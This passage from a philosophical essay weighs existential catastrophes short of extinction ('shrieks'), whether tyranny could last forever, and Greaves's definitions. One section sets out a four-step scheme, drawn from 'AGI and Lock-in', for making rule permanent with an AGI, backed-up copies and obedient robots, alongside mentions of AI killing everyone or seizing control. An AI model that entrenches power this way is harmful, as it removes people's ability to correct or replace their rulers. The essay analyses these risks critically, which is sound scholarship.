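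Some philosophers reason this way even about extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose work Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of people from being born. A shriek that leaves society contented need not cause either. James Lenman, as Bostrom summarizes him, thinks it largely doesn't matter when humankind goes extinct, provided that it doesn't happen too soon. If so, a shriek that shortened the future from a trillion years to a billion would do little harm. But this view concerns only the date of extinction, and a shriek can also make life worse in every century before then.

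The argument requires that the people really are well off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, includes "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese concept of a purpose in life. In these scenarios, people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because machines are better than they are at art, research and everything else that used to give life meaning. On a person-affecting view, this loss would count because it happens to people who exist.

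In its strict form, the view has an implausible implication. A permanent world tyranny would change who met whom and when, so after enough generations everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed in a free world. If their lives were hard but just worth living, the tyranny would not be worse for any of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Supporters can avoid it by adding that, if about the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse. This version is more believable because it implies that the tyranny is bad without implying that the contented society is.

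Bostrom quotes a passage by Robert Adams, on humanity's future as a shared project, that suggests a different reply. For Adams, the loss falls on projects that people are already engaged in, including their own cultural traditions, so the argument doesn't need the unborn as victims. He compares human history to a life, whose overall shape matters to us beyond any single experience in it. Someone who lost all curiosity at twenty and stayed cheerful until ninety would have harmed no unborn person, but many of us would still think something had gone wrong.

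Adams thinks we would owe the project respect even if we came from another planet and had some understanding of it, so he doesn't see this respect as mere loyalty to our own kind.

On his view, we have reason to regret a society that has given up on science, art and justice, but much less reason to regret one that continues all three on a single planet, since nothing in the passage requires 10^32 people rather than 10^16. His view also implies that destroying one people's traditions is a loss to the project itself, which answers the complaint in *Endgame Philosophy* better than adding up value does.

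### Futures worse than no future

Bostrom's 2013 scale of severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. In a note, he adds that the scale could have a further step, "hellish severity", because according to some theories of value, certain states are much worse than death. He doesn't explore this step, but for supporters of suffering-focused ethics it matters most. They give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness, so they judge a future mainly by how much misery it contains.

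Giving suffering more weight than happiness can reverse the ranking of two futures. Suppose the first has 10^16 lives, of which 99 per cent are good and 1 per cent, or 10^14, are as bad as the others are good. If good and bad count equally, it has 98 per cent of the value it would have if every life were good, and it is an acceptable outcome under Maxipok. If misery counts a hundred times as much as happiness, its value is 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. The second future is a shriek with only 10^14 lives, all of them good. It has lost 99 per cent of the potential, but its value on the same suffering-focused scale is +0.01, so it is better than the first.

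An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. One worry is that future civilizations might create vast numbers of artificial beings that can suffer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk, but this classification doesn't fit well, because the large future in the example loses too little of its potential to be an existential catastrophe, despite all its misery.

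Greaves describes another awkward case. A powerful sadist creates more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but it would not be permanent. Greaves thinks such cases are unrealistic, so it may be sensible to exclude them by requiring permanence. That is a fair reason for a working definition, but someone who cares mainly about suffering would consider the sadist's century one of the worst things that could happen.

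A deeper problem is that Greaves's formula uses extinction as its benchmark, so it picks out terrible events only if extinction is terrible. Suppose someone expects misery to outweigh happiness and puts the value of the future at −10, with extinction at 0. The benchmark, E(V) − E(V given X), is then −10. With α at 90 per cent, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it leaves the expected value below −1, so an event that improved the future from −10 to −2 would qualify. Greaves acknowledges the problem and says that people who don't think extinction is very bad would need another benchmark, but she leaves open what it should be.

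Bostrom anticipated the most extreme version of this view in 2002, when he noted that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it would be better not to exist, a voluntary end to humanity would be no disaster. But people might believe this wrongly, and Bostrom counts mistaken collective suicide as an existential risk, though an extremely improbable one.

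Wrongly ending humanity is worse than wrongly carrying on in one respect, because it can't be undone and people who carry on can still decide to stop later. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't help the victims of a permanent tyranny, who have no power to stop anything. A suffering-focused critic and Bostrom would both want to prevent such a tyranny.

### What uncertainty about values can settle

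Bostrom's more general answer is that nobody should be certain of their moral theory. He imagines an event whose only effect is to reduce biodiversity, without harming humans or any other being that matters morally. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. But if we are sure that losing it would not be good, we have a reason to prevent the loss, since it might be bad. He concludes that a future can count as an existential risk simply because we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad.

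The argument depends on being sure that the loss has no good side, a condition that shrieks often fail to meet. Anyone who takes suffering-focused ethics seriously will think that keeping humanity small might be good, because it would also limit suffering. We then have to decide how much weight to give each theory, and, as Cremer and Kemp point out, the usual methods tend to favour total utilitarianism once the possible population is large enough. Someone who gives total utilitarianism only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and multiplies that by the smallest of Bostrom's estimates, still finds 10^14 expected lives at stake, more than ten thousand times the present population. A theory this person almost wholly rejects then determines the conclusion, even though the argument began with modesty about which theory is right.

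Suffering-focused ethics can determine the overall ranking in the same way. Suppose someone is equally confident in the total view and in a view on which misery counts 10,000 times as much as happiness. If they put both on a common scale, they should prefer extinction to the large, mostly happy future described above. A ceiling on value would limit such effects but would not solve the problem of comparing theories. Moral uncertainty therefore supports keeping the question open more than it supports Bostrom's ranking of futures.

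### Four futures judged by four theories

Suppose that each of the following futures is permanent and that humanity could have had a large, free and happy one instead. The verdicts come from a fairly standard form of each theory, and its supporters might dispute the details.

| Future | Total utilitarianism | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused ethics | Adams's shared project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
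| Contented society that stays on Earth | Catastrophe: nearly all possible happiness is lost | No catastrophe: nobody is worse off for never existing | No catastrophe, and possibly one of the better outcomes | Acceptable if science, art and reform continue |
| Economy of unconscious machines, with no people left | Catastrophe: no well-being at all | Depends on whether the machines killed or harmed anyone | No catastrophe once it exists, because nothing suffers | Catastrophe: the project has ended |
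| Permanent tyranny in which most people are miserable | Catastrophe, possibly worse than extinction | Catastrophe for those alive at the takeover, and for later people on the looser version | Catastrophe, much worse than extinction | Catastrophe: the pursuit of a just society has been crushed |
| Vast happy population without freedom | Close to the best outcome if only happiness counts | No catastrophe, unless people now alive lose freedoms they need to live well | No catastrophe if there is really no suffering | Probably a catastrophe, since people can no longer direct the project |

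The tyranny is the only outcome that all four theories condemn. They disagree about how bad it is, because a total utilitarian counts the happy lives that never happen, while someone with a person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who exist. But a policy-maker could try to prevent it without first settling that disagreement.

Only total utilitarians consider the contented society a catastrophe. They are also the most willing to welcome the vast happy population without freedom. Cremer and Kemp have this kind of future in mind when they complain that purpose, virtue, love and justice play no central role in techno-utopia. A total utilitarian could reject this future by counting freedom as part of well-being, but would then have to say how much happiness a given loss of freedom outweighs. Whether this future counted as a triumph or a shriek would depend on the answer.

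The theories divide differently over the machine economy, because much depends on what the machines are like. If they turned out to be conscious and happy, the total utilitarian would reach the opposite verdict. Greaves adds that even unfeeling machines replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe if they went on to create many other beings with good lives.

Cremer and Kemp suggest that it may be easier to specify dystopias that are bad under most theories of value than to agree on what humanity's potential is. The table partly supports this. A list of shrieks made this way would include the miserable tyranny, but it would leave out the contented society and probably the machine economy, which is Bostrom's main example of a mature technology that nobody puts to good use.

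## Whether anything short of extinction can be permanent

A miserable world tyranny counts as a shriek under all four theories, but only if it never ends. If it falls after a thousand years and a free society replaces it, it isn't a shriek, however terrible those years were, because a delay of a thousand years loses almost none of humanity's potential. A tyranny that lasted as long as civilization could have would lose nearly all of it. Bostrom's claim that shrieks are comparable to extinction therefore depends on whether a surviving civilization can stay trapped for millions or billions of years.

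Some people think that only the extinction of the civilization humans began can have permanent effects. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism. Its supporters hold that the effects of world wars, global dictatorships and even radical changes of values all fade over the very long run.

### The case for scepticism

Every empire of the ancient world has fallen, including some that had no serious rival for centuries. Later peoples reused their roads and some of their laws, but for their own purposes. A sceptic sees no reason why this century's powers should last for a period a million times longer.

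The sceptic can accept that events have lasting effects. The murder of Julius Caesar probably changed who was born in every later generation, so in one sense its effects will last as long as humanity does. But nobody in 44 BC could have known whether it would make the distant future better or worse. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that an answer to the sceptic must identify an event that could easily have gone otherwise and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime. Those effects must also change what we expect the distant future to be worth.

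Bostrom's 2013 paper contains an argument that the sceptic can use. Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the less likely humanity's technology is to stay between the minimum people need to survive and technological maturity. It may rise out of that range, or it may fall towards a collapse from which nobody recovers, and perhaps to extinction. He finds an endless cycle of collapse and recovery especially hard to believe, because its cause would have to be strong enough to wreck global civilization every time but too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to keep coming back whatever the survivors had learned. Even for a single permanent collapse, he wants an explanation of why nobody would ever rebuild.

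Reviewers raised similar doubts about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares present-day society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes that society is especially malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of the book, and his main disagreement, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), was about value lock-in. He takes the term to mean a time when the values that control people's actions stop changing, which is stricter than anything a shriek requires.

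### The arithmetic of escape

Suppose a trapped civilization has the same chance, h, of escaping in every year. The chance that it is still trapped after T years is

(1 − h)^T

Even a small h makes a long imprisonment very unlikely:

| Chance of escape each year | Time by which escape is as likely as not | Still trapped after 1,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
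| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 90% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 7 in 10 billion | 1 billion years | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a regime must keep its yearly risk of losing control down to about 7 in 10 billion. Even a regime with a yearly risk of one in a million, which would seem very secure, would almost certainly fall long before then. This is the sceptic's strongest argument, because it covers every way the regime could fall, including ways nobody has foreseen.

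The calculation assumes that we know h. Suppose instead that we are 90 per cent confident that h is 1 in 1,000 and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10 billion. If we used the average of the two, about 9 in 10,000, survival for a billion years would be practically impossible. But if the lower rate is the true one, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the overall chance is about 9 per cent. Over very long periods, nearly all the probability of permanence comes from the possibility that h is close to zero. The sceptic therefore has to be confident that no regime could ever get h that low, which is a much stronger claim than that regimes usually fall.

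A civilization can also leave a trap by dying out, as Bostrom's picture suggests. Suppose a trapped civilization has a 1 in 100,000 chance of recovering each year and a 3 in 100,000 chance of going extinct. It will almost certainly leave the trap within 200,000 years, but it has only a one in four chance of leaving by recovery. If its future was otherwise secure, entering the trap destroyed three-quarters of that future's expected value. By the lower of Greaves's two thresholds, that is an existential catastrophe, even though the bad regime is temporary.

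### Whether the argument still works after technological maturity

Bostrom made his argument about stagnation, in which technology stays below its ceiling. In a flawed realization, technology has already reached that ceiling. There is almost nothing left to invent, so new inventions can't break up the old order, and one of the two ways out is gone.

A repressive civilization may also be unlikely to end by being destroyed. Bostrom gives several reasons to think that a mature civilization with good prospects would rarely be ruined later. Once it has many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet can't destroy it. Few dangerous technologies remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers can foresee threats and plan for them. He offers these as reasons for optimism about good civilizations, but none of them depends on the civilization being good, since a repressive one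 would also have colonies and superintelligent advisers.

After technological maturity, people can still change how they use their technology. A civilization that realizes 1 per cent of what is possible has plenty of room to improve, and if its aims drifted at random for long enough, we might expect it to stumble on better ones. This is the best way to extend Bostrom's argument to shrieks, but it implies that good regimes would be temporary too. Suppose that a new regime takes over every thousand years, and that only one in a thousand uses its resources well. The first good regime would arrive after about a million years, which is soon enough. But if nothing lasts, that regime will also fall after a thousand years, and civilization will be well governed for 0.1 per cent of its future.

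Such a civilization would waste nearly everything without being locked into any particular regime. For the waste to end, good arrangements would have to last longer than bad ones. They might, because contented people have less reason to rebel and a society that allows criticism can correct its mistakes. But anyone who relies on this accepts that some arrangements can last a very long time, and must then explain why bad ones can't.

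### How long institutions have lasted

The historical record is short by comparison with the periods at stake:

| Institution | Approximate duration so far, or until its end | How many times longer a billion years is |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1933–1945 | 12 years | 80 million |
| Soviet rule in Russia, 1917–1991 | 74 years | 14 million |
| United States Constitution, in force since 1789 | 237 years | 4 million |
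| Tokugawa shogunate in Japan, 1603–1868 | 265 years | 4 million |
| Ottoman Empire, about 1300–1922 | 620 years | 1.6 million |
| Christianity | 2,000 years | 500,000 |
| Buddhism | 2,400 years | 400,000 |
| Egypt under the pharaohs, about 3100–30 BC | 3,000 years | 330,000 |

The American constitution has lasted unusually long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years. Religions have lasted much longer than governments, perhaps because they can survive the fall of any one state. But they have also changed a great deal, and a first-century Christian might not recognize much of a modern megachurch service. Ancient Egypt's 3,000 years included some thirty dynasties and several periods of breakdown or foreign rule.

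A crude way to estimate how long an institution will last is to treat the present as a random moment in its life. One that has lasted t years then has a t/(t + T) chance of lasting another T years. By this rule, Christianity, which is about 2,000 years old, has about a 2 in a million chance of lasting another billion years.

These figures are good evidence that ordinary institutions don't last, but weak evidence about whether some new kind could. If a hundred states had existed at any one time over the past 5,000 years, we would have 500,000 years of observation, far too little to detect a risk of 7 in 10 billion a year. All past states also had mortal rulers, and nearly all had neighbours and changing technology.

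Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past turbulence needn't continue, but a roulette ball stops because of friction, so MacAskill has to identify something that would slow history down. His main candidates are technologies that give people more control over the future, and political changes that leave fewer outsiders able to disrupt the plans of those in control.

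### What ends totalitarian regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the political side of this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 chapter in a book that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones were short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether these endings were inherent in totalitarianism or merely lucky. Three cases are too few to tell, especially since one ended because foreign armies invaded.

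Caplan considers succession the most important weakness. A founder may be ruthless enough to hold the regime together, but the next leader often isn't. One participant in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion on Caplan's blog, suggests this is because a dictator eliminates everyone almost as ruthless as he is on his way up, then watches for challengers once in power, so only milder people are left when he dies. North Korea may have avoided this by keeping power in one family, though another participant doubts that heredity is a good way to select for brutal competence.

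Foreign rivals make it harder for a totalitarian state to keep its leaders committed to the system. The state could try to raise future leaders in complete isolation so that they never lose faith, but then it would fall behind freer countries. To keep up, it has to expose potential successors to outside ideas that may demoralize them. A world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because there would be no other country to fall behind or to admire.

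Technology could weaken the remaining checks. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains Caplan's argument that better surveillance could expose dissidents before they organize, and that new methods of controlling behaviour could stop people from wanting to dissent. If leaders lived much longer, the regime would rarely have to replace them.

The step from "no foreign rivals" to "no rivals" is the weakest part of this account. Generals and ministers can overthrow a ruler without help from abroad, and in a world state they would have much more to gain. An Econlib reader also noted that dictators often use a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, which a world dictator couldn't do. Another reader disagreed, citing Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. Egypt's many dynasties suggest that both readers have a point, since isolation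 may preserve a type of government without protecting its rulers.

Caplan later put the probability at 5 per cent that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours treats this as the probability of a perpetual regime, and considers the risk much lower than Caplan does. But a thousand years is far from perpetual. If a regime had an even chance of surviving each thousand years, one that had already lasted a thousand would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching ten thousand. Caplan's argument makes a very long tyranny believable, but a shriek would also require something that prevents the regime from eventually collapsing.

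### Institutions that AI enforces

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman propose such a thing in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task that people can. Forethought summarizes the argument with the example of a single dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
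2. It gives the AGI enough power to do so, for example by ensuring that every military and police robot obeys the constitution and defers to the AGI when the text is unclear. The robots also stop anyone from building rivals that are not loyal to it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

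MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Here the interpreter can be copied as well as the founding text. A human institution can copy its text perfectly, but it has to keep replacing the people who interpret it, and each generation reads it a little differently.

World government isn't necessary. One country could use the same method at home and then either become dominant or keep a stable share of power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty by building their military machines to obey it, if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to be sure they would.

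Copying protects far better against independent failures than against a flaw that all the copies share. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction in any year, and the guards replace losses at the end of the year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 1 in 10^30, which is negligible even over a billion years. But because the copies share the same design, someone might find a flaw that disables all of them. If the chance of that is 1 in a million each year, the system is more likely than not to fail within 700,000 years, however many copies there are.

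The argument depends most on the claim that a perfect copy of the machine will act on the same goals. If the goals were in a separate file, the designers could keep that file unchanged while the machine learned. But the goals may be mixed up with everything else it knows, so that learning about the world changes what it tries to do. Reloading the original is meant to catch such changes, but the original may be a poor judge. After 100,000 years, it would be reloaded into an unfamiliar society and have to assess successors that understood far more than it did. It could trust their account of what was happening, or it could study until it understood for itself, but that much learning might change its goals in the same way.

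I think this is the best objection to the proposal, but it is weaker against a regime that doesn't care about progress.

A regime of that kind could forbid most changes, so the original would wake up in a world much like the one it left. There would also be fewer discoveries to confuse it after technological maturity.

Even if the builders failed to give the AGI the right goal, the result could still be permanent, because an AGI enforcing the wrong constitution could use the same backups and robots to keep enforcing it.

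### Rulers who never die and subjects who never rebel

Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. His death would not have forced a succession. But thousands of Stalins probably would not have worked together peacefully, since each would have shared the original's suspicion of rivals and his wish to be in charge.

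A ruler might deal with this by editing the copies, or himself. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and someone who chose to want to obey a teacher could also choose to want never to lose that desire. A single moment of enthusiasm would be enough to make such a change, and afterwards the person would not want to reverse it.

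Rulers could design their subjects too. MacAskill thinks most future minds will be artificial and their makers will choose their desires. A dictator wouldn't need to watch subjects who could never want to rebel. A free society might also make its values permanent by mistake. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who gave their children exactly the approved values of the day would end it.

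If people kept reproducing in the ordinary way, natural selection could eventually undermine a regime. A billion years is about 40 million human generations, and over even a small part of that time selection could favour people who were better at resisting or deceiving their rulers. A regime could avoid this by allowing only exact digital copies, which don't vary, or by selecting children's genes, but it would have to control reproduction everywhere. If even a few minds could copy themselves with small changes, selection would begin again, and the minds that spread fastest might not be obedient.

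### Star systems that are easier to defend than to attack

Even without a world government, territory might stop changing hands through conquest. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that, with mature technology, a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous and a target light years away is difficult to hit. Defenders might also surround themselves with protective dust clouds, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to capture.

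The first division of space could then last indefinitely. If space belonged to whoever claimed it first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. The division might also happen quickly. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

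Nobody has fought a war between stars, so the claim about defence is mostly a guess about technologies that don't exist. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill accepts this but replies that at technological maturity there would be no new ways left to find, though that helps defenders only if they are ahead when invention stops.

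Strong defences keep out armies, but they don't stop the people inside from changing their minds, and a persuasive message can cross space at the speed of light. For the original owners' values to last, each system would also need something like an incorruptible AGI or a population that never changes. And if systems escape independently, the loss is unlikely to be total. If each has a 1 in a billion chance of escaping each year, about 63 per cent would have escaped after a billion years, and each could use the same defences to protect its freedom. Divided space therefore seems more likely to produce permanent partial losses than a complete shriek, unless nearly all the settlers start out with the same bad values.

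### Power that becomes more secure with time

The chance of escape is very different if h falls. MacAskill describes one way this could happen, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. Their first technology only has to keep them in power until they can get something better, so it doesn't have to last a billion years.

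Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and the same chance in each later period, with every period twice as long as the one before. It takes 27 periods to cover a billion years, and the regime's chance of keeping power through all of them is about 6 per cent. If the risk also halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, its chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. With a constant 10 per cent risk per decade, it would almost certainly lose power within a thousand years.

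Permanence depends on whether power makes itself more secure. Sometimes power becomes less secure over time, as when an ageing regime grows corrupt or stops hearing bad news. The historical examples in Forethought's essay are mixed. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209–1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the essay also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who executed Catholics a few years later. Both queens tried hard to entrench a religion, and Mary's attempt failed almost as soon as she died.

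MacAskill's explanation of why people would keep trying is more convincing. Staying in power usually helps people achieve whatever they value, and giving it up may let in a regime they consider monstrous. If rulers lived much longer, they would also have selfish reasons to keep power. He also expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, to give one country or alliance a decisive lead and to create dangers that make surveillance seem necessary.

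He expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Neither estimate comes from a calculation, and both depend on AGI arriving fairly soon and then transforming technology.

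### What follows if the sceptics are right

If only extinction has permanent effects, the smaller improvements that Maxipok's critics want would fade, but so would the shrieks that Maxipok aims to prevent. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi conclude that scepticism about other permanent effects therefore supports a narrower rule, Max-PS, rather than Maxipok. Under Max-PS, people should maximize the probability that the civilization humans began survives.

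The two rules can recommend opposite policies. Maxipok counts against a surveillance system that lowers the risk of extinction but raises the risk of permanent tyranny by more. Max-PS favours it, because the sceptic expects any tyranny to end. Max-PS would also favour the strong world government that MacAskill and Assadi use as an example against Maxipok.

The difference is larger still for AI. If an AI killed everyone and built a civilization, that civilization would still have begun with humans, so Max-PS gives no reason to prevent it. Many sceptics would want to reply that the AI's civilization would be worse than ours. But Forethought points out that they would then be predicting how the character of a civilization affects the distant future, which they had said was impossible. They would need to explain why they can make that prediction about AI and humans but not, for example, about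 American and Chinese dominance.

Extinction may not be as permanent as the sceptic assumes either. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If these civilizations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction is only about a quarter as valuable as it first seems. Bostrom is more doubtful that another species would take our place, particularly if the disaster also killed the great apes, and he notes that intelligent successors might lack the qualities we value.

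On MacAskill's figures, a permanent shriek could be much worse than extinction. After extinction, others could settle the space we left empty, but a worthless civilization that defended its territory would keep them out. If those others were as good as we are, extinction would lose a quarter of the value at stake, while the shriek could lose all of it.

Few people can be certain that lock-in is impossible, and partial doubt has milder consequences than Max-PS. Someone who thinks a world tyranny would have a 10 per cent chance of lasting forever, and otherwise expects a full recovery, should think it would reduce the future's expected value by about a tenth. That is too little to count as an existential catastrophe by either of Greaves's thresholds. But preventing a 10 per cent risk of such a tyranny would still be worth as much as preventing a 1 per cent risk of losing the whole future.

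## Whether the loss is sudden or slow, and when it has happened

People living under a new world tyranny could not tell whether it would last forever or fall within a century. If it lasted forever, the loss would have happened at the takeover, though people might not be sure of that for thousands of years. Calling this a "slow disaster" mixes up three lengths of time: how long the decisive change takes, how long people must wait to know that it was decisive, and how long the loss lasts.

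In ordinary history, a sudden loss can do far more lasting damage than one that builds up slowly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden loss of control over AI to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, when the army ended 46 years of democratic rule. The takeover was quick and obvious, and the dictatorship lasted 17 years. Chin compares a gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Financial markets had taken years to move to automated high-speed trading. Then one large sell order, and the algorithms' reactions to it, wiped almost a trillion dollars off American share prices, which recovered in less than half an hour.

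The loss from a shriek is permanent, because a shriek is an existential catastrophe, but it can still happen suddenly. An asteroid impact, for example, is sudden even though the deaths it causes are permanent.

| Outcome | How long the decisive change takes | When people can know | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by an engineered virus | Perhaps days or weeks | When symptoms appear, possibly after everyone has caught it | For good, unless another civilization takes humanity's place |
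| Takeover by an upload | Perhaps very little time | At the takeover, though they may not know that it is permanent | As long as civilization could have lasted |
| Evolutionary whimper | Perhaps a short time, although the effects take much longer to appear | Perhaps only when it is too late to stop | As long as civilization could have lasted |

### How competition could erode what we value

The evolutionary whimper is the strongest candidate for a slow disaster. Bostrom describes its mechanism in eleven steps, which he offers as a suggestive story rather than a proof.

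Human evolution is slow mainly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Evolution in a posthuman world might be very fast, because uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also predict which traits would soon be useful and change themselves in advance.

The danger is that this evolution would favour agents that spend everything on growth. They would gradually overtake agents that spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls "hobbies", activities that we value but that bring in no further resources. Humans enjoy play, presumably because it helped our ancestors to survive, but nothing guarantees that the useful activities of the future will be ones we value. They might not even involve consciousness.

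Hobbyists could lose this competition in a relative or an absolute sense. If hobbyists and pure growers begin with equal resources, and the hobbyists' resources grow by 0.05 per cent a year and the growers' by 0.1 per cent, then after about 9,200 years the hobbyists would be a hundred times as rich as when they started but would own only 1 per cent of everything. Bostrom thinks this relative loss would be a whimper only if the lost potential were great enough. The example assumes that someone enforces property rights almost perfectly across enormous distances. Without that enforcement, the growers could take what the hobbyists had, and the hobbyists might die out, which would be an absolute loss.

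A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a rival society without the tax would grow faster and eventually overtake it. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton may offer protection, though a singleton could still contain a great variety of independent groups.

The argument assumes that hobbies put agents at a competitive disadvantage. If curiosity, friendship or play kept making agents more productive, competition would preserve them. Bostrom allows for this by predicting a whimper only if no singleton forms and evolution doesn't favour the activities we value.

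The decisive change may come long before the damage. Bostrom thinks this competition could be difficult or impossible to stop once it begins, so the only feasible way to avoid the whimper may be to prevent the competition from starting. A few decisions about who may copy themselves, or who may send out the first spacecraft, could make the decline unavoidable while life was still excellent. People born thousands of years later would live through it without having had a chance to prevent it.

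### A shriek that may already be under way

Bostrom describes a shriek in progress in only one passage, note 25 of the 2002 paper. The note gives an exception to his remark that work on existential risk brings little emotional reward because these risks don't currently make any living creature suffer. He suggests that a posthuman future may be desirable in large part because it includes many of the people alive now. In that case, the 150,000 deaths worldwide each day are part of "an ongoing, potentially existential, disaster (a shriek)".

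The same assumption underlies his view that even a smooth transition to posthumanity could be a shriek if it were eighty years away. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 4.4 billion people would die in that time.

Both claims hold only if we define "desirable" with special reference to people who are currently alive. Bostrom writes that this condition carries "a profound axiological problem" (a problem about what is valuable), which he doesn't try to solve. Person-affecting views make the condition easier to accept, but a total utilitarian would reject it because people born later could enjoy the same future.

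If we do accept it, this shriek has no decisive moment. Each day's deaths come to about one in 40,000 of the people alive in 2002. Everyone knows that people are dying, but nobody can yet know whether the delay will end as a shriek. By Bostrom's description, it becomes one when it lasts until almost everyone alive now is dead, and a medical breakthrough next year could still save most of them.

Because of the phrase "currently alive", the answer also depends on the generation. Nearly everyone who was alive in 1900 has died without becoming posthuman, so for them the shriek is already complete. Someone born this year could consider the same history a success if the transition came within their lifetime.

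### Three definitions and the dates they give

We need a definition of catastrophe to say when one has happened. Greaves compares definitions based on the loss of actual value, expected value, or potential.

Under the definition based on actual loss, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People can therefore be certain that an event qualifies only in hindsight. Shortly after a takeover that looked permanent, the regime might still soon fall, in which case no existential catastrophe would have occurred.

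This definition could also count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe. Helping the stranger slightly changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, and one of the people born as a result might found a permanent tyranny a century later. To avoid this, Greaves considers counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami. But most of the loss from extinction lies in the centuries afterwards, so that rule would exclude extinction too. Another solution is to count only reasonably predictable harm, which leads towards a definition based on expected value.

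Greaves reads "potential" as the expected value of the future because she sees problems with two other definitions. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. She objects that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. The second is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This definition would leave out many of the catastrophes people fear, including permanent dictatorship, because they involve humanity not acting well.

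Under Greaves's expected-value formula, an event is an existential catastrophe if the loss of expected value passes the threshold α, which is 90 or perhaps 50 per cent. Greaves also has to explain what it means for an event to remove expected value, which is harder than it seems.

### Secret Lock-in

In a case Greaves calls Secret Lock-in, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime's AI technology has made its rule permanent. Only the dictators' inner circle knows this, so everyone else may go on hoping until humanity dies out.

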